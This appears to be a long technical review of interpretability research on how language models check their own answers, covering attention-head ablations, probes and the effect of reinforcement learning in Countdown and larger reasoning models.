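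In the altered trace for target 62, the model still writes "62" after "not" even though the heads had been turned off. This is compatible with the copying account, because the heads may be back on by that point, or other heads could fetch the number.

### Consistency heads in models that check someone else's sums

The best evidence on how heads compare numbers comes from Bertolazzi and colleagues, who tested four existing models without training them further. Each prompt contains a short word problem and a worked solution, and the model must judge whether the solution is valid. Each problem requires adding two single-digit numbers whose sum is between 10 and 19. The researchers put a wrong number in either the equation or the final sentence, and paired each faulty prompt with a correct version. They wrote eight templates and generated 6,000 pairs for each template and type of error.

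To find the circuits, they used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for each component. The estimate is

effect of an edge ≈ |(z_faulty − z_correct) · G|

Here z is the activation that the edge carries in each version of the prompt, and G is the gradient, or how quickly the lead of "invalid" over "valid" changes as z changes. The approximation treats the network as linear between the two activations, so it can be inaccurate for an edge that leads into a sharply curved function.

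The researchers ranked the edges on 5,000 pairs per template. They started with the top 100 and added 20 at a time until the circuit reproduced 99% to 101% of the full model's response to the error on the remaining 1,000 pairs. They then kept only the edges that recurred across templates. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this left 245 edges for errors in the equation and 53 for errors in the final sentence. The two circuits share 49 edges, which alone recover about 79% of the response to the first kind of error and 83% of the response to the second, so the model seems to detect both kinds of error in much the same way. Most of the important edges are in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer.

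The researchers found attention heads that they call consistency heads, such as L12H2 in the Qwen2.5 model. When the solution contains "5 + 8 = 13" and ends with 13 apples, L12H2 attends strongly from each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the result. When the two numbers are 13 and 16, attention between the first digits stays high, but attention between the second digits is low. Other heads do the opposite and attend strongly where the numbers differ.

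This is close to the near-miss test that nobody has run on Countdown, and the result is what the matching account predicts. Attention depends on whether the digits agree, whereas a head that only fetched the earlier number would attend to it in both cases. However, every number lies between 10 and 19, so the first digit is always "1" and an error can only change the second. Without pairs like 52 and 62, where only the last digits agree, the data can't show whether a head at the last digit also takes the first one into account.

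### The errors that consistency heads miss

If these models detect errors by comparing written numbers, they should miss an error when it appears in both places, as in the earlier example of Jane's 16 apples. Bertolazzi and colleagues found this weakness in all four models. They counted a pair as correct only if the model flagged the faulty version and accepted the correct one.

| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places | Consistency heads patched |
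|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% | 6, in layers 12 and 13 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% | 2, in layer 13 of 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 12% | 6, in layers 4 to 10 of 28 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 90% | 41% | 5, in layers 10 to 16 of 32 |

The mathematics model is the most striking case, because it is nearly perfect when the numbers disagree and nearly always wrong when they agree, even though it can do the sum. In both Qwen models, the consistency heads are a little before the middle of the network, at about the same relative depth as layer 17 of 36 in the Countdown model.

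The researchers then ran the models on solutions with the same error in both places, but gave the consistency heads the attention weights from a prompt where only the equation was wrong. The models caught many more of the errors. As a control, the researchers patched the same number of other heads. The patch changes where the heads attend but not what they find there, so the result suggests that the attention pattern itself indicates a mismatch, which again favours matching over copying. But the researchers also multiplied the patched weights by 3.1 to 3.4, depending on the model. Attention weights normally add up to 1, so the heads were writing far more strongly than they would on their own. The experiment shows that these heads can push the verdict towards "invalid", but not how much they contribute at normal strength.

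Probes could decode the correct sum from the Qwen2.5 model's hidden states only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the written numbers. In another experiment, the researchers made this missing information available to the check. They took the layer 22 hidden state at the first digit of the result and added it to the layer 1 hidden state at the second digit. At the "1" of "16", the model is predicting the next digit, which should be 3, so the patch adds this 3 where the written 6 enters the network.

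Accuracy on errors repeated in both places rose by around 81%, presumably percentage points, since it started at 12%. Accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall much. Similar patches helped the mathematics model and Phi-3 a lot, and Llama less. The results suggest that the 1.5-billion-parameter model can compute the sum and compare numbers, but finishes the sum too late to use it in the comparison.

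This timing explanation doesn't account for every difference between the models. It fits Phi-3, which has some information about the correct sum in its middle layers and catches the most repeated errors. But the mathematics model catches the fewest, even though probes on its middle layers also reach moderate accuracy.

The study favours the matching account, at least for models judging a finished solution. It also counts against one form of the relay account, in which the network first works out whether the arithmetic is right and the heads then pass on the result. Another form is still possible for Countdown, in which earlier heads compare the candidate with the target and pass the result to layer 17. The study examined four other models, so it doesn't show directly what reinforcement learning did to the Countdown model. The obvious next step is to plot the layer-17 heads' attention after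 wrong candidates, digit by digit, as the consistency-head study did.

### Correctness that the model holds but may not use

The relay account gets some support from evidence that correctness can be predicted early in a search. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter transformer from scratch on a harder version of Countdown, with six numbers and targets from 100 to 999. The training traces came from a search program and explicitly marked returns to an earlier state. Early in the trace, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end.

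Nwadike and colleagues then tried to improve the search by adding vectors to the model's activations. They tested probe directions, differences between average activations, and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely, but none helped consistently. A network can therefore contain readable information about correctness that is little use for steering its reasoning, and an accurate early probe in the Countdown model would not by itself show that the layer-17 heads relay what the probe detects. The comparison is loose, though, because predicting whether a whole search will succeed is harder than detecting that 62 equals 62.

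### When a verdict depends on the path

All three accounts assume the verdict depends only on the candidate and the target. A model could also base part of its verdict on the search so far. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, found this problem in small transformers trained to imitate a solver.

Their main task was 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause holds. A clause such as "v₁ or v₂ or not v₃" holds if at least one of its three parts is true. A solver tries a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backtracks if some clause can no longer hold. The researchers trained models with about 6 million parameters from scratch to predict the next token in 5,000 solver traces on 50-variable puzzles. An ordinary program worked out the consequences of each choice and wrote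 the current state into the text. The transformer only had to choose the next variable and value or signal a backtrack.

The right time to backtrack depends only on the current state, because once a clause is broken, the steps that led there don't matter. To see whether the models had learned this, Phua and colleagues collected 28,420 pairs of situations with the same current state but different earlier steps. The models chose the same next action in only 71.4% of pairs. Some of the disagreement is about which variable to try next, where several choices can be reasonable, so the figure overstates how much earlier steps affect backtracking.

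A separate benchmark tested only the decision to continue or backtrack. It compared ordinary attention with a masked version that lets each step attend to the problem and its own state but not to earlier steps. The solve rates in the table come from complete searches, and AUROC measures how well the models separate broken states from sound ones.

| Attention | Solved, history kept | Solved, history removed | AUROC, history kept | AUROC, history removed |
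|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.5% | 4.8% | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Earlier steps masked | 28.9% | 93.4% | 0.904 | 0.904 |

With ordinary attention, the models did better on the benchmark than the masked ones as long as the history was present. A test on ordinary traces would therefore have made them look like the better verifiers. Their weakness appeared only when the history was gone. Removing it also gives these models a kind of input they never saw in training, which probably explains part of the drop. The paired test is cleaner in this respect, because both members of each pair have a full history. (The masked models solve few puzzles in long texts for a different reason: the text runs past the range of positions they saw in training.)

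Randomly dropping earlier steps during training, with a probability of one half, did not end the reliance on history. AUROC still fell from 0.942 to 0.735 when the history was removed. A small network that received only features of the current state solved 99.2% of the puzzles, so the state-based rule was not hard to learn.

### Looking for the same problem in Countdown

The Countdown model learned from rewards for correct answers instead of from a solver's traces, so it doesn't necessarily share this weakness. But similar shortcuts are available in its responses. The model could rely on how far the search has progressed, since early lines are less often correct. Repeated equations are an even better cue. If the model has already rejected an equation, it could reject it again without comparing any numbers and almost always be right.

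This affects how to read the altered trace for target 62, where the model rejects the same correct equation on two lines in a row. The second rejection may come from the disabled heads or from the "(not 62" one line earlier. To separate these causes, a researcher could leave the heads on, insert a false "(not 62)" after a correct candidate, and make the same equation come up again. The model should then write "this" if it compares the numbers and "not" if it relies on the earlier verdict.

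A fuller test would follow Phua and colleagues in holding the state fixed while varying the history. For a Countdown verdict, the state is just the candidate and the target. One could sample many responses to the same puzzle and pair those that reach the same last line after different failed attempts. For example, one response might find 68 − 11 + 5 on its second line and another on its eighth. If only the two numbers matter, the lead of "this" over "not" should be about the same in both. The pairs should also include wrong candidates, and some pairs should have the same number of "(not 62)" marks in both responses, so that the effect of extra copies of the target isn't mistaken for an effect of the search history.

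Blocking attention to all the earlier attempts would be simpler, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the unfamiliar mask might have caused it. Phua and colleagues found that models trained with a stricter version of their mask solved 61.5% of 3-SAT puzzles under that mask but only 27.0% under the looser one, even though the looser mask gave them access to more of the text. Natural pairs avoid this problem. Running the same pairs with the three heads removed would also show what the rest of the network contributes to the verdict. If the lead then varied with the failed attempts but no longer with the candidate, that would mean the heads supply the comparison and the rest of the network supplies a guess based on the search so far.

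## Whether reinforcement learning built the mechanism

The Countdown model was trained from Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned from a great deal of arithmetic before reinforcement learning began. Its layer-17 heads may already have been able to match a candidate with a target. Reinforcement learning could have created the comparison, strengthened an existing one, or only made the model write verdicts more often. Each possibility implies something different about how the base and trained models would judge the same attempts.

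| If reinforcement learning... | Base model's verdicts | Trained model's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| created the comparison | No better than guessing | Accurate |
| strengthened it | Better than guessing | More accurate, or with a larger lead for the right word |
| made the model use it more | About as accurate as the trained model's | No more accurate, but far more frequent |

### The base model with five worked examples

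To compare the two models, Lee and colleagues needed the base model to write verdicts in a fixed place, so they put five worked Countdown puzzles in its prompt, using the trained model's format. The base model could then solve new puzzles in that format without any change to its weights. They then repeated their ablations, adding an "out-of-range" category for responses that no longer followed the format.

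Removing the target-attending heads almost always stopped the base model from accepting correct candidates, if partial successes count. Removing only the three layer-17 heads had a weaker effect in the base model than in the trained one. Lee and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in a few heads. They compare this with a finding by Prakash and colleagues (2024), who studied how language models track entities and concluded that fine-tuning enhances mechanisms a model already has.

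The stronger part of the inference is that a mechanism already existed. If the base model distinguishes matches from misses after reading five examples, its weights must already contain some way of doing so, because the examples can show it which task to do but can't add a new operation to its weights.

It is less clear how accurately the base model judges its candidates. If its test set follows the original design, the set includes only puzzles that the model solved and accepted. A base model that rejected half of its correct candidates could still supply 300 such puzzles, and so could one that accepted many wrong candidates. Lee and colleagues don't give error rates for either model's verdicts, so the ablations can't show whether training made the verdicts more accurate.

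Removing 33 heads may also weaken the model's ability to follow the five worked puzzles in its prompt, because heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token help a model continue patterns. The out-of-range category covers responses whose format breaks down, but not responses that keep the format and default to "not", which is probably the more common verdict in the examples.

### The prompt changed along with the model

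Lee and colleagues included examples in the base model's prompt but not in the Countdown model's. The difference in how much the three heads matter could therefore come from training or from the prompt.

| | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Doesn't use the format | Removing the three heads is less effective |
| Countdown model | Removing the three heads is near perfect | Not reported |

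Giving the Countdown model the same five examples would complete the comparison. If the three heads also mattered less with those examples, the prompt would explain at least part of the difference. This is quite possible, because the examples add many numbers and several copies of "(this works)" to the text. Heads that contribute little in a short prompt might help by attending to similar lines in the examples.

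*Comparing Verification of R1 and Base Models*, Lee's post of 20 March 2025, describes a test of the base model that doesn't use worked examples. Lee showed the base model attempts written by the trained model and asked it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether each was correct. In the printed example, the numbers are 79, 17 and 60, the target is 36, and the attempt is "79 - 60 + 17 = 19 + 17 = 36". Lee compared the probabilities of the two answers before and after switching off the 29 hand-picked heads, and concluded that the base model uses the same mechanism as the trained one.

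This resolves the worry that the examples created the behaviour, but the task is different. The prompt ends with "Therefore, the final answer is", so the model gives its answer several tokens after the last occurrence of 36. Heads that compare numbers at the candidate's position can affect the answer only if later heads carry their result forward. Lee also switched off all 29 heads together, so it is unclear whether switching off only the three in layer 17 would have been enough.

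### Three heads chosen on the trained model

Lee and colleagues found the three heads by removing heads from the trained model until it failed every test. Removing a set chosen this way will probably disrupt another model less, even one with an equally concentrated mechanism. The base model, for example, might depend on three other heads. A fairer comparison would repeat the search on the base model and then test each model's smallest set on the other. If fifteen heads had to be removed before the base model failed, that would be good evidence that training had concentrated the mechanism.

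A small shift in the model's default verdict could also look like concentration. Suppose that, after a match, the three heads add 4.5 to the lead of "this" over "not" both before and after training, while the rest of the network adds 0.3 before training and −0.3 after it.

| After a match | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 4.8, "this" | 4.2, "this" |
| Three heads off | 0.3, "this" | −0.3, "not" |

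The heads have the same function in both models, but removing them changes the verdict only in the trained one. Reinforcement learning might well have shifted that model's default toward rejection, since it probably discourages false acceptances more than false rejections. Lee and colleagues measured verdicts, which can't distinguish a shifted default from stronger heads. Measuring how far one verdict leads the other could distinguish them.

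### How little the weights changed

*Comparing Verification of R1 and Base Models* also compares the weights Lee had linked to verification (the 29 heads and a set of MLP output vectors) before and after training. The cosine similarity is always 1, and the length usually changes by less than 0.00001. Lee takes this as a reason to expect the same mechanism in the base model, and notes that an earlier study found similarly small changes after preference training.

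These two measures are not very sensitive to a small change of direction, though. If a vector of length 1 moves by a small distance ε at right angles to itself, then

new length ≈ 1 + ε²/2

cosine similarity ≈ 1 − ε²/2

For ε = 0.004, the length changes by 0.000008 and the cosine is 0.999992, which rounds to 1. A vector could therefore move by 0.4% of its length and still fit the figures in the post. The length of the difference between the old and new vectors would show the change directly, but the post doesn't report it.

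The training settings suggest changes of roughly this size. If Lee and colleagues used Adam, the usual optimiser, each update moved a weight by about the learning rate, 0.000001. After 1,000 updates in random directions, a weight would have moved by about 0.00003. If a typical weight is about 0.02, that is a change of about 0.16%.

Small weight changes can still add up, because training moves weights throughout the network in directions that increase reward. If each of the 36 layers lowered the lead of "this" by only 0.02, the total would be 0.72, more than the 0.6 needed in the example above. The model's writing style also went from loose prose to one fixed layout in the same training run, which is further evidence that small weight changes can have large effects on behaviour.

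The weight comparison also leaves out the heads outside Lee's list of 29, and the post doesn't mention the gate and up-projection weights, which determine when a neuron is active. To locate the relevant change, a researcher could copy the base model's layer-17 head weights into the Countdown model. If removing the three heads still disabled acceptance, training must have made them more important by changing other weights.

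### Base models that already check their work

Behavioural evidence also suggests that Qwen2.5-3B could check attempts before this kind of training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (March 2025) trained this model and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen improved much more, and its responses already contained verification and backtracking before training, whereas Llama's did not.

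Gandhi and colleagues then showed Llama example responses with these behaviours before starting reinforcement learning. Llama improved about as much as Qwen, even when the examples contained the right kinds of reasoning but wrong answers. Reinforcement learning apparently worked well once a model checked its attempts often enough for successful checks to be rewarded. This fits the idea that training makes existing checks more common. However, the result doesn't show which heads perform them, and Llama might have developed its own checks with longer training.

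### More checking without better checking

Yu and colleagues deliberately trained their tiny transformers to check their own steps before applying reinforcement learning. They first trained the models on worked multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles. A program then labelled the models' own steps as right or wrong, and the models learned to predict those labels. Yu and colleagues then applied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method similar to PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same problem instead of using a critic. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

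Most models became more accurate at multiplying numbers of up to eight digits, the range they had trained on, but hardly improved on nine- and ten-digit numbers. They rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues call this an optimistic bias and say the models traded one kind of error for another rather than becoming better at checking.

Their formula for the cost of checking suggests why. In the same notation as before (μ for good proposals, e₋ for false rejections and e₊ for false acceptances), the expected number of attempts in a solution that needs n steps is

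n / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

In the earlier example, with μ = 0.5, e₋ = 0.2 and e₊ = 0.4, two thirds of the accepted steps are good, and the model needs 1.67 attempts per step. If e₋ falls to 0.05 and e₊ rises to 0.55, it needs 1.33 attempts per step, but the share of accepted steps that are good falls to 63%. With a limited budget, finishing more solutions can be worth the small loss in quality. Yu and colleagues add that a model can make this shift by adjusting a few parameters in its output layer.

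In a further experiment, models could skip the check. When training responses were sampled at a temperature of 1.25, which makes token choice more random, the 4-million-parameter model learned to check often, especially on hard multiplication problems. At a temperature of 1, it rarely checked even after training. So how often a model checks itself depends partly on how much it explores during training, and is weak evidence of how good the checks are.

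The Countdown model may have shifted the other way, towards rejection, because a false rejection does so little harm. But here too, training could have made the model more successful and more likely to write verdicts without making it any better at comparing two numbers.

### Heads that appear during training

If reinforcement learning builds a new mechanism, comparing checkpoints should show it forming. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Every 100 training steps, they traced a circuit with a refined form of edge attribution patching. They called an attention head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

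Training the model to imitate written solutions produced many emergent heads. About half had appeared by step 100, and most lasted until the end. Switching off about ten of them sharply lowered scores on every benchmark, often to near zero. GRPO produced far fewer emergent heads, and these came and went as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of pathways the model already has.

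This fits a small set of heads becoming more important in the Countdown model, but "emergent" is easy to misread. It means that a head's connections now rank high enough to enter the circuit, and a small change in strength could cause that. Park and colleagues in fact show that some of these heads already affected the original model. When they halved the output of heads from an early GRPO circuit in that model, its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 56 to 63, while its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest fell from 13.3 to 3.3. (The contest has 30 problems, so this means one solved instead of four.)

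The prompts add a complication similar to the one in the Countdown comparison. To trace each circuit, Park and colleagues contrasted typical openings from the two kinds of model, such as "To determine the molecular" and "Okay, so I have this problem". Some emergent heads may therefore reflect a new way of starting an answer. The researchers don't single out heads for verification. When they repeated the study on a small Llama model, GRPO activated many more heads, and they guess that this is because a weaker starting model needs broader changes.

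Their checkpoints point to a gap in the Countdown study, which compares only the start and end of training. If heads gain and lose importance during training, the three in layer 17 might be the most important set at the final checkpoint but not at the one before it. Repeating the head search at several checkpoints would show whether they became important gradually and stayed important.

### Old features in a new arrangement

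In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) tracked what three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters represented as they learned noughts and crosses through GRPO. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program could work out the best move in each one. After training, the models chose a best move 27% to 76% of the time. The original models did so 0.4% to 8.0% of the time when the researchers forced them to use the same answer format, so learning the format doesn't explain most of the gain.

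Nagar and Tan trained probes on the hidden states of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after this training. The probes could already identify whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the position was legal, all with a perfect AUROC of 1.000. Three scores for harder properties, including the tactical situation and the board's symmetry, barely changed. One fell from 0.861 to 0.856, another fell from 0.686 to 0.684, and the third stayed at 0.70.

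The prominence of the information changed. Nagar and Tan used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and plotted the results on a two-dimensional map. They measured how cleanly positions with different labels separated along the map's main axis. In layer 12, the separation score for whose turn it was fell from 5,285 to 316, while the score for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330.

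The researchers found no sign that the model chose its move from this rearranged information. They took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied the hidden state from one board into the run on the other. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying and 12 when the hidden state came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 did not change the model's behaviour.

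Probing the Countdown base model would therefore be informative, but it would not be enough to show whether reinforcement learning built the mechanism. A probe might decode "candidate equals target" equally well before and after training, even if only the trained model used that information for its verdict. Nagar and Tan also measured hidden states at the end of the prompt, so they would have missed a check made while the model wrote its reasoning, which is when the Countdown model does its checking.

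In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that formatting played a larger role. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and tracked its features with one autoencoder, kept fixed across all checkpoints. The largest changes were in late layers. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and mathematical notation, while those that grew weaker included names and units from the problems.

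Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised its share of correct, properly formatted answers from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly. It rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after another 2,000 training steps, so longer training improved more than formatting.

Du and colleagues also looked at 29 problems where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's most likely answer was wrong before reinforcement learning, but which it solved afterward. The original model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts, so training made correct solutions more likely on problems the model could already sometimes solve. A similar test would work well on Countdown. If the base model already gives the right verdict in most of its samples, training may have done little more than make that verdict reliable.

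### Whether the model needs its written search

A model could also write more verdicts without relying on them for its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how much answers depend on the written reasoning before them. They cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer at once. If pₖ is the probability of its eventual answer after k tokens and p_T is the probability after all T tokens, the score is

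CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A score near zero means that the model was about as sure of its answer before it wrote the reasoning as afterwards.

Researchers trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks, with rewards based on the final answer. The score fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On 17 tasks, it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Where both measures ended low, models trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

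The score rose on Countdown, among other tasks, which makes sense because a model that has to search gains a lot from writing down its attempts. The rise is fairly good evidence that rewards can make a model depend on its written search in Countdown, although this was a different training run from Lee and colleagues'. It doesn't show that the model depends on the verdicts, because cutting the text off before the successful line removes both the verdict and the equation the model needs for its answer. A better test would keep the line but replace "(this works)" with "(not 28)".

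### Created, strengthened or used more often

The idea that reinforcement learning created the mechanism fits the Countdown evidence worst, at least for the comparison itself. The base model had no reinforcement learning on this task, yet two quite different tests suggest its verdicts depend on heads that attend to the target number. One test removed 33 heads and the other removed 29, and the two sets partly overlapped. Training probably did teach the model to express the result as "this" or "not" at a fixed point, since the base model needs examples to write in that format.

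The evidence most clearly supports the view that reinforcement learning made the model use the mechanism more often. In the Countdown run, an early response contained a single verdict, while later output had one on every line. Gandhi and colleagues' results also support this view, and the tiny transformers show that checking can become more frequent without becoming more accurate.

It is plausible that reinforcement learning strengthened the mechanism, but Lee and colleagues' main evidence for this is the difference in how much three heads matter. Selection, the prompt or a shifted default could also produce that difference. A simple test could avoid most of these problems by running the base model, without worked examples, over responses written by the Countdown model. After a few lines ending in "(not 28)", the base model would have seen the format for a rejection but not for an acceptance.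 If the probability of "not" then dropped sharply at the first correct candidate, the base model would already be comparing candidates with the target. Repeating the test at later checkpoints, with and without the three heads, would show whether the drop grew during training and whether it came to depend more on those heads.

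## Looking for the same mechanism in larger reasoning models

The Countdown model is small and does only one task, so its three heads might be peculiar to it. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, using the same kind of five-example prompt as for the base model. The larger model has similar MLP vectors and many heads that attend to the target. But disturbing its verdicts required removing hundreds of heads, and even then the model usually corrected itself a few words later.

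### Converting the probe

Finding the valid and invalid vectors requires a probe. Lee and colleagues converted their existing probe instead of training a new one for the larger model. The conversion was necessary because the existing probe's vectors have 2,048 numbers, while the larger model's hidden states have 5,120. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a method for such cases, called Emb2Emb.

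Both models use the same vocabulary, and each stores one vector per token for computing that token's score. Emb2Emb takes 100,000 random tokens and looks for the table of numbers A that best turns the small model's vectors into the large model's. If u_w and u′_w are the two vectors for token w, A is the table that makes

Σ_w |A·u_w − u′_w|²

as small as possible. The converted probe is then A·W.

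Suppose the small model stores "yes" as (1, 0) and "cat" as (0, 1), and the large model stores them as (0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Then A turns (a, b) into (b, 2a, b). A probe direction of (0.9, 0.1), which is mostly "yes", becomes (0.1, 1.8, 0.1), which is still mostly "yes".

The method works only if the two models arrange their tokens in a similar way. To check this, Lee, Weber and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens in one model and correlated these similarities with those of the same pairs in another. The correlations were high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but low for Gemma 2. Base and instruction-tuned versions of a Llama 3 model had a correlation near 1, so the fine-tuning that produced the 14B model probably left its token vectors suitable for the method. The researchers also converted vectors that steer the smaller Llama models towards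 behaviours such as refusal, and used them to steer the 8-billion-parameter version. They did not test any Qwen models.

With the converted probe, Lee and colleagues found vectors like these in the 14B model (Chinese words translated):

| Vector | Nearest words |
|---|---|
| 32, 497 | deletion successful, success, succeeded, favorable |
| 37, 5399 | equal, same |
| 30, 10150 | no problem, no worries, NoError, harmless |
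| 36, 10079 | not losing, NotNull, can afford, can endure |
| 31, 5164 | did not, fails, not enough, cannot |
| 46, 12380 | neither, none, nobody, cannot |

The first four look like valid vectors and the last two like invalid ones. All 14 examples in the paper are in layers 30 to 46 of 48, again in the second half of the network. The vector for "equal" and "same" is the most interesting because it would suit comparing two numbers. Others are vaguer, and several of the invalid vectors just promote words for "not" in various languages.

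The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the conversion produces some of it. Emb2Emb uses only word vectors, so it should preserve mainly the part of the probe that word vectors can express. In the Countdown model, W[1] lies near "Exactly" and "yes". The converted W[1] should lie near the same words in the larger model, and the neurons closest to it will promote such words. Any good language model presumably has neurons that make "success" or "cannot" more likely, whether or not it uses them to check answers.

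Lee and colleagues could have avoided this problem by training a second probe. With the five examples in its prompt, the 14B model writes "this" and "not" at fixed points too, so its own responses supply the labels. If the new probe and the converted one pointed in similar directions, that would be real evidence of a shared signal. (It would also settle which probe belongs to which layer. The Countdown model has one for each of its 36 layers, and the paper doesn't explain how they map onto 48.)

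### Removing hundreds of heads

Five worked puzzles make the text much longer, so each head spreads its attention over more positions. Lee and colleagues therefore lowered the attention threshold from 10% to 5%. They then used the same score as before to rank the heads that passed, and removed them in that order.

| | Countdown model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 576 | 1,920 |
| Attention threshold | 10% | 5% |
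| Heads that pass | 33 (5.7%) | 552 (29%) |
| Smallest set found | 3 (0.5%) | 351 (18%) |
| Usual effect of removing that set | Rejects the correct candidate and searches on | Rejects the correct candidate, then accepts it |

In the last row, the 14B model marks a correct candidate "(not 62)" but then writes something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues count this as a partial success and take it as a hint of a larger verification circuit.

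That may be right, but the heads are probably on again by the time the model writes "Wait", as with the Countdown model's partial successes, so they could be responsible for the second check too. The second check is also easier than the first, because the text now contains "62 (not 62", with the two numbers almost side by side. The 14B model may also reconsider partly because it learned from reasoning text in which "Wait" often introduces a second look, though that wouldn't explain why it then gets the answer right. It would help to know how often the model writes "Wait" after rejecting a candidate that really is wrong.

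The result depends heavily on the attention threshold:

| Heads removed | Result |
|---|---|
| All above 10% attention | 0.4% full success, 25% partial |
| All 552 above 5% | Mostly partial successes |
| 351 of the 552 | Near perfect with partial successes, and more full successes than with all 552 |
| All above 2.5% | Many more responses that break the format |

With the threshold that worked on the Countdown model, the 14B model rejects a correct candidate in only about a quarter of cases, and it nearly always accepts the candidate afterwards. Lee and colleagues suggest that the heads with between 5% and 10% of their attention on the target make up for the missing ones. The results in the table could also mean that the model still works after losing some heads and gradually breaks down as it loses more, whatever those heads do.

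Removing 351 heads works better than removing all 552, which is odd if every target-attending head helps with verification. Some of the other 201 may push towards "not", so the model accepts more easily without them. Or removing them may cause responses to break the format, so they no longer count as successes.

The count of 351 heads is only an upper limit, because a poor ranking of the heads inflates it, so these results don't establish that verification takes 0.5% of the heads in one model and 18% in the other. If only three of the 552 heads mattered and the ranking placed them at random, reaching the last of the three would take about 415 removals on average. A count of 351 could therefore come from a small group that the ranking failed to pick out, or from a mechanism spread over hundreds of heads. The 10% run does rule out the simplest version of a small group, in which a few crucial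 heads all put more than 10% of their attention on the target, because removing every head above that threshold did not disable the verdict.

Removing almost a fifth of a model's heads also calls for a good control. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) concludes that an ablation alone is not evidence of a specific role, and that held-out controls are needed to tell a repeatable effect from arbitrary disruption. In discussing the 14B model, Lee and colleagues give no figures for random sets of 351 heads. A random set of that size drawn from the whole model would include about 100 of the target-attending heads, so it would be better to draw from the 1,368 heads that failed the filter, matched by layer as far as possible.

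Park and colleagues zeroed about five to ten "reasoning heads" from their circuits in another distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Three of four benchmark scores rose, one by 13 points, and the fourth fell by less than 4. Removing heads linked to trivia questions gave similarly mixed results. These results suggest that a model of this size can lose a handful of heads without much harm, though benchmark scores don't measure the effect on the model's checks in particular.

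### What distillation and shared ancestry leave open

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the R1-Distill series as models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning text written by R1. The 14B model therefore learned to imitate R1's reasoning rather than being rewarded for its own correct answers. Despite its name, it did not go through R1's reinforcement learning. Even if the test finds similarities with the Countdown model, it can't show that reinforcement learning produces the same mechanism at a larger scale.

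Both models are also built on Qwen2.5, in its 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions. The Qwen team presumably trained these on much the same data, and Lee and colleagues' test of the smaller base model suggests that it already had heads of this kind. The similarity between the two models may therefore come from Qwen2.5. Running the ablations on plain Qwen2.5-14B would show what the fine-tuning added. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also learned from R1's text but has a different base model, so testing it the same way would show how much depends on Qwen.

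### Signs of correctness when the answer isn't in the prompt

In the 14B test, the target is still in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues studied the more common case, where a model has to judge an answer without being given the correct one. They gave mathematics and logic problems to six reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Five were R1-Distill models. Only the sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning.

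They split each model's reasoning into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new line of thought. They used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to find the answer in each chunk and compare it with the known solution. They then trained a small classifier on the last layer's hidden state at the end of each chunk. The best classifier was often a linear probe.

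The tables include AUROC scores for probes on R1-Distill-Llama-8B for the datasets GSM8K (school word problems), MATH and AIME (competition problems), and KnowLogic (logic questions).

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

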